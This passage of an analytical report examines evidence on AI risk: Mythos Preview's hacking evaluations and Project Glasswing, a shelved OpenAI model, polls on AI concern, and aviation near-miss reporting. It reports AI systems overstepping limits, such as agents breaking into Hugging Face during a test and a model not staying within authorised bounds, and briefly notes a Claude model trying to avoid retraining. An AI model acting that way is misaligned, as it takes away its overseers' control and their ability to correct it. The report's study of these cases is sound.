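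In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, people did see a fabricated news bulletin that showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. She won with about 63 per cent of the vote. One lopsided election cannot show what a fake would do in a close one. The American midterms of 3 November 2026 are too recent for studies like those of 2024.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published when the company announced Mythos Preview, warned that AI would soon let many more people find and exploit software flaws, and that the consequences "could be severe". In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company expected many other developers to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and that cyberattacks could become much more frequent if those models were released without safeguards. That period runs from December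 2026 to June 2027, so nobody can yet say that the forecast has failed.

Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations, and Anthropic added about 150 more in June, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available, so it is a slight exaggeration to say that Anthropic "withheld" a finished product.

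#### Was the danger real?

Finding a flaw is different from building an exploit, the code that turns the flaw into an attack. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says the model's skill at building exploits was one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview independently and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step sequence that the institute thinks would take a person 20 hours. It took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. A newer version did so in six of ten, and in three of ten attempts it completed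 a second simulation that no earlier model had finished (results quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). But the simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

Many people thought the announcement was publicity. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, examined Anthropic's own test on the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview had built a complete exploit in 72.4 per cent of attempts, but nearly all of those used the same two flaws. Without them, the rate fell to 4.4 per cent. Another model had found the flaws, Mozilla had already repaired them, and the test left out some of the browser's defences. The post also complained that no partner had confirmed any specific finding. That was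 fair in April, but Mozilla then fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that it had found while testing the model.

The investor Marc Andreessen suggested another motive, asking whether Anthropic simply lacked the computing power to serve everyone (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*). This is plausible, since the company was having frequent outages at the time, but a shortage of computing power would not make the model any less dangerous.

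Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, thought Anthropic's Mythos launch was a publicity effort but the danger was real. In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, published on Schneier on Security, he called the launch "very much a PR play" that had worked on reporters. He noted that the security company Aisle had found the same flaws using older, cheaper, publicly available models. But he wrote that everyone panicking was right about the problem, even if nobody could predict its timing. If older models could already find such flaws, Mythos was less special than Anthropic implied, but the danger was more widespread.

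Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure the ability to build exploits. Epoch found the improvement in discovering flaws harder to judge, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use, and searching much harder turns up more flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw.

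#### How much did Glasswing repair?

Anthropic said in its first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Outsiders cannot check that total. Anthropic gives more detail about open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The table compares its latest count (Anthropic, 2026) with the figures for May, some of which come from Coopersmith's mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

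| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Repairs are delayed mostly because people have to confirm each flaw, write a report and design a fix, and the maintainers are often volunteers. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. David Lindner, the security chief of a software company, predicted the difficulty in April, when he told Fortune that his industry already had a pile of known flaws "that we just don't fix". The count also excludes repairs that maintainers didn't announce.

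Schneier found the numbers suspicious, objecting in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic does publish a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each flaw, so that outsiders can later check that it has not altered the details. When Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined this ledger in September, it listed 202 repairs, while Anthropic claimed 421 in its summary (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. Garrity still considers such models very useful for finding flaws.

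Repairs help only if attackers cannot easily find another flaw. *Cybersecurity after Mythos*, from the newsletter MTS, argues that flaws are probably limited in number, because the model found one 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system rather than a thousand. This inference is reasonable but rests on very few examples. If it is correct, defenders with early access would have a lasting advantage.

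#### What happened afterwards

Garrity also found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help by the end of June, or 1.3 per cent, close to the rate of about 1.4 per cent for flaws in general (Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). Glasswing accounted for 126 of the published flaws, and attackers had exploited one, which is unremarkable because the general rate would predict about two. Garrity concluded that people had overhyped the danger relative to the evidence so far, but added that this "doesn't mean the risk is imaginary."

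Some headlines left out his caution. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, wrote that almost none of the flaws are exploited, and the headline of CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) included the words "the threat level has not changed".

Garrity's data cannot support that conclusion. He counted attacks on flaws that researchers had found and published, often so that someone could fix them. We would expect few attacks if the fixes worked, but also if the danger was small. His count supports the narrower claim that flaws found by AI are no more attractive to attackers than other flaws. To learn whether AI makes attackers more dangerous, we have to look at how they use it. The security company Recorded Future (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 most attackers used AI to improve existing methods and seldom used it to run autonomous attacks.

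If maintainers had patched only 12 per cent of the reported open-source flaws by November, defenders of Glasswing can hardly cite patching as the main reason attackers left the rest alone. The restriction on access is a better explanation, since attackers could not use Mythos Preview. Another is that attackers may have had easier methods, such as stolen passwords, and did not need new flaws.

The release of comparable models should help separate these explanations. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch answers that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Anthropic gave its partners was much better at building exploits. Anthropic has since put models of this class on general sale with filters, so an absence of harm after such a release could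 mean that the filters work.

Meanwhile, 21 notable organisations reported about 2,500 software flaws of high or critical severity in July, about five times the monthly record before Mythos, though Epoch AI (2026) cautions that some of the increase may come from people looking harder. The same month, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, using at least three previously unknown flaws.

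It is unclear whether Glasswing averted serious harm. The danger appears to have been real, because independent tests and an actual break-in both showed that AI models can carry out such attacks. But nobody has shown that criminals would have used Mythos Preview to cause a disaster. The clearest case of prevented harm in Anthropic's May report is much smaller. The model helped a bank block a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

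### A model that nobody outside has used

On 28 September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

If GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused harm, the public will never see that harm. OpenAI eventually released GPT-2, so everyone could see what happened once it was no longer withheld. With Mythos Preview, outsiders can at least examine the repaired flaws and the British tests. Neither kind of evidence is available for GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI repairs the model and releases it without trouble, that will show only that the repaired version was safe enough.

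The decision probably cost OpenAI sales, which is some evidence that its managers took the test results seriously, but it doesn't show that they were right. OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing how often the model exceeded its limits and what it did, or by letting independent testers repeat the work. Until then, whether the managers were right remains undetermined, and people will tend to judge by what they already think of the company.

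### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

In December 2024 the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. The charge is strongest if advocates predicted a catastrophe from a particular system or by a date that has passed.

Specific predictions of AI harm that have already been refuted are hard to find. One advocate asked for examples on Twitter and received none. The search was weak, because most of the advocate's followers were sympathetic to AI safety and fewer than 10,000 people saw the request. But critics who say such predictions have failed often give no examples either, and the examples they do give tend not to be failed predictions. The open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models contained no prediction that the next model would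 be a disaster. In the same year, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 5 to 20 years, a period that does not end until 2043.

GPT-2 and the election deepfakes are also poor examples. OpenAI worried that GPT-2 would be used for spam and propaganda, not that it would cause extinction, and many of the loudest warnings about deepfakes in the 2024 elections came from journalists, officials and business leaders.

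Advocates often answer that asking for a precaution is different from predicting a disaster. Zvi Mowshowitz compares their critics to someone who sees no wolf and so accuses the villagers of crying wolf when they propose that a boy watch the sheep. The distinction is sound, since a person can want a smoke alarm without expecting a fire this year. But a precaution can still be badly judged, and some proposals were. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, suggested strict rules for a class of models that it thought could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. The class was so broad that it included models already on the market, which have not caused a catastrophe. The proposal did not predict that they would, but readers could understandably remember it as a failed prediction.

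Exaggeration does more obvious damage. In late 2024 researchers published an experiment in which a Claude model sometimes tried to avoid retraining under conditions they had set up. A popular Twitter account presented this as a warning that readers and everyone they loved "might be dead soon", and one of the researchers tried to correct the impression. Some advocates reply that careful language has never produced urgent political action. They may be right, but people who are told that death is close will have good reason to trust the next warning less if nothing happens.

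The charge of repeated failed predictions is therefore mostly unfair so far, but it could become fair. The advocate who asked for examples has accepted that it will be reasonable to say the movement cried wolf if AI capable of overpowering humanity does not appear by about 2035.

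## Has support for AI safety measures fallen in quiet periods and risen after incidents?

If people take the absence of a catastrophe as proof that AI is safe, their concern should have fallen between the spring of 2023, when warnings of human extinction reached a wide audience, and July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It should then have risen. Companies and politicians who dropped safety measures in the quiet years should also have cited the lack of harm as a reason. American polls and the events of 2026 allow a rough check of these predictions.

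### Concern about AI since 2023

Pollsters can measure a change in opinion only by repeating a question in the same words. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post in which 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. People can worry about a risk without thinking it is high, so the 40-point gap doesn't show that opinion changed between the two polls.

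Since 2023, three pollsters have each asked Americans their own question about AI repeatedly. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). YouGov asks how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023).

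| Answer | 2023 | Lowest since | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 52% (August) | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | 31% (2025) | 39% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April) | 36% (December 2024) | 45% (April) |

Concern about extinction fell up to the end of 2024, as the preparedness paradox would predict. It went from 46 per cent in April 2023 to 43 per cent in YouGov's poll of November 2023, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36 per cent for a year later. The later samples were much smaller than April's 20,810 people, with a margin of error of about four points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a ten-point fall. However, the open letter calling for a six-month pause had appeared only a month before the April poll, so some of the fall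 may be due to the story leaving the news.

Concern then rose again, still without a catastrophe. YouGov (2025) found 37 per cent of Americans worried about extinction in March 2025 and 43 per cent in June. The figure reached 45 per cent in YouGov (2026), a survey of 1,099 people that ended on 2 April, three months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Answers to other questions moved the same way. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. Americans were by then about as worried as they had been three years before.

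Pew's average stayed steady while two age groups moved in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026 the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42 to 55 per cent, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59 to 47 per cent. A fifth of the older group turns over in three years, as people in their late forties replace those who turn 65, but this would account for only about two of the 12 points. So concern did fall in one large group while nothing terrible happened. But Pew didn't ask these people why, and concern barely changed among those over 65 during the same period.

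Fear of job losses is a likely reason for the recent rise in general concern about AI. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64 to 71 per cent in Pew's surveys between 2024 and 2026, and from 56 to 70 per cent in Quinnipiac's between 2025 and 2026. Fear of job losses explains the fear of extinction less well. In YouGov's surveys, the share of workers who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell from 48 per cent in August 2024 to 31 per cent in June 2025. Concern about extinction rose during at least part of that time.

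YouGov's June 2025 survey is also relevant to the suggestion that well-behaved chatbots make people relax. Among those who used AI at least weekly, 51 per cent expected it to be good for society and 27 per cent expected it to be bad, while only 26 per cent of all Americans expected it to be good. Harmless experience may reassure people, or people who already like AI may use it more. Knowing more about AI, unlike using it more, seems to go with greater concern. In the late 2024 poll, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 per cent of everyone.

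### Support for rules

Public support for regulating AI was high both before and after the summer of 2026. In the April YouGov survey, 75 per cent wanted more regulation and 4 per cent wanted less. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research organisation concerned with American competitiveness, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In a Fox News poll in May 2026, 80 per cent of voters preferred rules that protect the public, while 19 per cent preferred rules that promote innovation.

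Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported on 13 July that 89 per cent of respondents would require companies to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems, and 80 per cent would let the federal government block a risky one. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards. The questions differ, so the results cannot show whether support rose or fell. They do show that most Americans wanted rules even after three quiet years.

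Agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, though, and few voters treat AI as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left it off their list. A politician who ignored AI before the summer therefore risked few votes, even among people who believed the worst warnings.

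### Why did Anthropic drop its pause pledge?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The preparedness paradox would predict this kind of decision, because the pledge was burdensome and had been in place for years without a disaster.

But Anthropic still acted afterwards as if the danger remained. In April it kept Mythos Preview from the public. By 1 September it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models. That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the company, wrote on 9 September that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and that the company did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*).

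Competition is a more plausible motive than complacency, because a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals however dangerous it thinks the technology is. Public concern was also rising when Anthropic made the change, so the company was not following a public that had stopped worrying.

The harshest criticism of Anthropic came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI before joining the company. He resigned in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", complaining that they believed the warnings and kept going anyway. People who think the warnings are a sales strategy can also explain the dropped pledge, since a company that never meant its warnings would have no reason to keep an expensive promise. Both criticisms explain what Anthropic did without relying on the absence of harm.

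### From the break-in to the White House

The second prediction can be tested against the incidents of summer 2026. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but the AI systems had gone beyond the tests in ways that outsiders could verify.

Developers responded by pausing some of their training. Congress and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, made inquiries into AI companies. (An inquiry that becomes public after an incident may have begun before it, so the order of the headlines is a poor guide to the cause.)

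A resignation later set off the loudest public argument. As an essay in Prospect points out, Coxon was 27 and fairly junior, and philosophers and computer scientists had been making the same claims for years. Still, his posts and Hubinger's reply led the news, and the reply alone had more than 37 million views. On the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September, Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". Prospect suggests that the posts may have been a final straw for people already uneasy about AI. If so, the incidents could have caused that unease, but so could three years of news about jobs, deepfakes and data centres.

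Amodei published his call for a slower pace within days, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed that the industry should pace itself. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence the same month, and that President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race. It also cites a Politico survey of 13 to 15 September in which 48 per cent of 2,064 adults favoured a pause in AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue.

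Trump refused to put "brakes" on the industry. In a post on 19 September he promised not to "hinder or stifle" its growth and said that the existing criminal and civil courts could deal with anything bad. At the end of the month he met technology executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. He has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", which is as close as any leading politician has come to calling the risk illusory. But he was saying this shortly after a run of incidents, when he could no longer point to a quiet period as evidence.

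Polls taken before and after July show no sign of a large jump in public concern after the incidents. In YouGov (2026), a survey conducted from 9 to 11 May, 71 per cent already thought AI was developing too fast. In late September the figure was 64 per cent in a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC (reported in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The two polls are hard to compare because the pollsters recruit respondents differently, so the lower figure doesn't show that the incidents reduced concern.

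The best repeated survey question is reported in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about extinction, compared with 61 and 44 per cent by September 2026. Both groups had lived through the same quiet years and the same summer, so events alone cannot explain why only liberals became more worried. Some of the change among liberals may have come before July. People's reactions to the incidents probably depended on whom they trusted to interpret them, and conservatives were hearing from a president who opposed a slowdown.

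### How sceptics read the same events

In the autumn of 2026, several writers argued that fear of extinction was misplaced. Their reasons differ from the one the preparedness paradox predicts.

In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) argues for regulating AI through existing law, although the title seems to promise an argument that an earlier scare came to nothing. Such an argument could easily overlook that lockdowns and vaccines held down the Covid-19 death toll. The subtitle criticises rushed regulation, and Michael Lind's case is about how to regulate. He argues that there is no "one" AI, only a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, communications and defence, so governments should adapt the laws that already cover those fields. He notes that Lina Khan, a fierce critic of big technology companies who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, also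 wants prosecutors to use existing laws. One could accept all this and still think AI very dangerous. Lind's argument would be weaker against a danger that crosses every field at once, such as a system that escapes its developer's control.

The Prospect essay accepts that AI could disrupt essential internet services or, with difficulty, help someone make a biological weapon. But it argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from such risks and towards a story in which only the industry's own geniuses understand AI. It quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who worries that rules designed for "a future fantasy" would leave today's power untouched. The essay argues for different safety measures, and its argument does not depend on whether earlier ones succeeded.

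Gary Marcus likewise thinks that AI is already doing harm and that extinction by 2030 is not a serious prospect. His main reason is that he has never seen anyone explain well how machines would kill every last person, even if they were superintelligent and wanted to take over. He doesn't credit safety work with keeping the danger small, and he complains that none of the work sponsored by the most pessimistic camp has produced a "demonstrated, implemented solution to the core problem". So he thinks that the risk of extinction is low and that mitigation has largely failed, which is nearly the reverse of the preparedness paradox.

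In a CSIS article that calls AI the latest in a series of panics, James A. Lewis cites a pundit's 2019 forecast that a pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. He answers that Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years, treating that toll as a refutation without mentioning the vaccines and lockdowns that reduced it. Yet in the same article he accepts that nuclear war was a real danger to humanity and credits the dismantling of arsenals with reducing it. Lewis can recognise successful prevention when he already believes in the danger, so people's prior beliefs may decide which quiet outcomes they credit to prevention.

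### Why have governments done so little?

Most Americans say they want stricter rules but have not got them. One reason is competition with China, which Trump gives for refusing to slow down. The public partly agrees with him, but competition explains his position better than it explains public opinion. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Most also wanted development to slow down, and very few wanted to stop it. Both are possible only if China slows down too or the United States has a lead to spare. When the AP-NORC poll asked what the government should treat as highly important, about eight in ten people chose keeping AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half chose competing with China.

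Lobbying is another factor. Birnbaum reports that Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 midterm elections to support candidates friendly to AI and to lobby for light regulation. Nobody has measured how many votes in Congress the money changed. But Jain's poll suggests why it could work. Only 6 per cent of voters put the issue near the top, so a legislator who sides with the companies has little to fear. John Coffee described the same imbalance in banking between organised firms and the unorganised people whom the rules protect.

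Distrust of the companies may have more complicated effects. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI executives with the tobacco companies of the 1950s, which asked for more research to delay regulation. He argues that AI executives talk about the end of civilisation so that politicians will forget about discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that the executives who signed the call for a moratorium in March 2023 did not observe one. That September the European Commission's president repeated the words of a different open letter, which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had published in May. She later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

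This sequence is poor evidence of a strategy, though it is suggestive. The March letter asked all developers to pause together, so a signatory who kept developing AI when the others did may still have sincerely wanted a pause. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked than that they made a secret agreement. Even Marcus, who blames talk of doom for making the companies richer, thinks at least some of them really believe it.

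Distrust seems to increase public support for rules, whereas we would expect it to reduce support if it made people dismiss the warnings. In Verasight's poll, 43 per cent thought industry-drafted regulations were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9 per cent thought they were meant mainly to protect the public. CBS found that doubts about whether companies would manage AI responsibly accompanied a wider call for government restrictions. Suspicion hurts the companies' own proposals, including the voluntary accord, more than it hurts the case for regulation.

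### What the record can show about cause

The polls rule out the simplest version of the prediction, that concern about AI falls steadily as long as nothing terrible happens. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which quiet periods lower concern but something else raises it. AI became much more capable during these years, and people saw more of it at work, at school and in the news. If each quiet year lowered concern by three points and each year of visible progress raised it by three, the result would be a flat line like Pew's, even though the quiet was having the effect that the preparedness paradox describes.

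The polls also don't show how many people knew that any mitigation was taking place. A person who became less worried in 2024 may have decided that the danger was imaginary, trusted the companies' safeguards, or just stopped reading about AI. The preparedness paradox applies only to people who decided the danger was imaginary, and only if safeguards had prevented the harm. It is doubtful that safeguards had done so in 2024, when the models were weaker and much of the quiet was probably due to their limited abilities.

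High support for rules is also hard to interpret. In Wlezien's thermostat model, people keep asking for more of a policy until they get it. Americans in 2026 had seen little federal regulation of AI, so they may have been asking for it because they did not yet have it. A country that passed strict rules and then had ten calm years would be a better test of whether success makes people doubt the danger.

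The timing is some evidence that incidents lead companies to act, since developers paused training within weeks of finding out what their agents had done. It is much weaker evidence that incidents bring binding rules, because the main federal response by the end of September was an unenforceable agreement. To tell whether the incidents changed minds, pollsters would need to have asked the same people the same questions just before and just after each disclosure, and checked whether they had heard about it. Even then, the polls would only measure the effect of escapes that ended without mass harm. Whether people respond to those with alarm or relief may depend on how the companies describe them.

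## What can near-miss reports show about prevention?

A dangerous event that ends harmlessly can help investigators even if it doesn't change public opinion. It can show that a hazard is active, and often which safeguard prevented harm. Because accidents are rare in aviation, people in the field have collected this kind of evidence for decades.

### How aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

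The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead, because it expected people to report more freely if the regulator could not find out who they were. The result was the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it handles a report:

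1. A pilot, air traffic controller, flight attendant, mechanic or anyone else involved sends NASA an account of something that seemed unsafe.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. They are mostly former or current aviation workers, but NASA does not let them hold jobs with the FAA or an airline at the same time.
3. If the report describes a continuing hazard, the analysts send an alert, without names, to an organisation that can correct it.
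4. They combine reports of the same event, and sometimes telephone the reporter for more detail.
5. They remove anything that could identify the people involved, return the part of the form that bears the reporter's name, and destroy the original.
6. They add the most useful reports to a public database.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) gives people a reason to file reports. A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it within ten days will not face a fine or a suspension, provided that the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also have found no violations by the pilot in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation if another source reveals it, and NASA passes on reports of accidents and crimes with the names attached.

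The ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. In February 2026, a slower month, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, but some organisations act anyway. In 2023 it issued a notice about a place where aircraft circle while waiting to continue. The FAA confirmed that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the circle, and promised to correct them by 5 October.

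Nobody will ever know whether that discrepancy would have caused a collision. NASA itself calls the accidents that the system has prevented "unknowable". A near-miss report can show that a hazard existed and that somebody agreed to remove it. That doesn't prove that harm was averted, but it shows much more than a year without a crash does.

### What near misses add to a clean record

*Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a NASA publication, notes that incidents are much more frequent than accidents, and that the crews survive to explain what happened. United's near miss in 1974 had revealed that a crew could misread that instruction, which no number of normal landings at Dulles would have shown.

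A more recent accident shows how much such records can reveal, and how little they achieve if nobody acts on them. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the nation's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001. The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. Its chairwoman, Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress an account of the data that existed before the accident:

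| Record | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports to one programme, 2020 to 2024 | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport, about 18 a year |
| Automatic cockpit instructions to avoid another aircraft, 2023 to 2025 | About 15 a month within 10 nautical miles of the airport |
| Radar data, 2018 to 2025 | Helicopters on two routes came within 500 feet of aeroplanes 5.6 times a month on average |
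| Proximity data, 2021 to 2024 | Aeroplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically 390 times a month |

For years, the airport had many warnings of such a collision before one happened. Some of the reports described problems that investigators later found in the accident, such as helicopters flying above their recommended altitude.

The FAA had access to most of this information and missed the pattern. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, the agency mostly reviewed the encounters one at a time, to see whether anyone had broken a rule. One automated system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none as a near collision. Control tower staff did use reports to identify the site of the eventual accident as a hotspot. They proposed changing the helicopter routes, but people higher up resisted.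 The board also heard that managers often discouraged reporting because reports made the tower look bad.

The people who could have reduced the danger did not always know about it. A helicopter could set off a warning in an airliner's cockpit without the helicopter's pilot ever finding out. Homendy reports that one helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been involved in such events. This is good evidence that the information was useful and that other operators might have acted on it too.

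### Why the reports cannot be counted

The Washington records also show why voluntary reports are a poor measure of how often something happens. Pilots filed about 18 reports a year with one programme, while the radar data imply about 67 encounters a year within 500 feet on two routes alone. The two records use different definitions, so the gap isn't an exact count of unreported events. The FAA warns that nobody verifies most ASRS reports and that people differ in what they choose to report. It advises against using the reports to determine trends, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards.

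A rise in reports may mean only that people have become more willing to report. Suppose an industry has 1,000 near misses one year and its workers report 10 per cent of them. The next year it has 800 and they report 20 per cent. The number of reports rises from 100 to 160 although the danger has fallen. According to Flight Safety Foundation, air traffic controllers' reports rose from about 1 per cent of the ASRS total to about 10 per cent in 2010 and 2011, around the time a new reporting programme for controllers began. Controllers had probably become more willing to report, since they are unlikely to have suddenly become ten times as error-prone.

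A fall in reports is equally ambiguous. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from a charter-aviation safety group, recorded 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. The group said that flying might have become safer or that fewer people might be taking part. In 2020 the ASRS received 39 per cent fewer reports than in 2019, and the obvious explanation is that the pandemic grounded many flights.

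Some safety managers nonetheless try to predict serious accidents from the number of minor ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele object that nobody has found Heinrich's original records, so nobody can check the figures. A single ratio is also unlikely to hold for hazards as different as kitchen knives and gas explosions.

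Minor and serious events would rise and fall together if the ratio between them were fixed, but AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* describes a case where they did not. The total number of runway incursions in the United States, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be, fell by about 1 per cent, while the number of severe ones apparently rose from nine to 13. With numbers this small, an increase at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time even if the true rate had not changed. The figures therefore don't refute Heinrich, but they are a reason not to assume that fewer minor events mean fewer disasters. A minor event is a useful warning when it has the same cause as a possible major one, as United's escape did.

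Hospitals adopted incident reporting with less success. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14 per cent of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Staff often did not realise that an event counted as harm, and hospitals made few changes in response to the reports they received. The ASRS may also miss most events, since nobody knows how many occur. But its independent analysts look for hazards and alert whoever can correct them, whereas the hospital systems sent reports to the reporter's own employer.

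### Must a developer report an AI near miss?

AI developers stop many attempts at misuse that nobody outside the company hears about. Whether they have to report one depends on what counts as an incident. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has published definitions, and volunteers contribute to a public collection of cases called the AI Incident Database. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws. They treat an event that somebody stopped before it did harm in different ways:

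| Definition or law | What it covers | Must a developer report an event stopped before harm? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions (2024) | An "incident" leads to harm, and a "hazard" could plausibly lead to an incident | No. The event may be a hazard, but the definitions create no duties |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | No. Submissions are voluntary |
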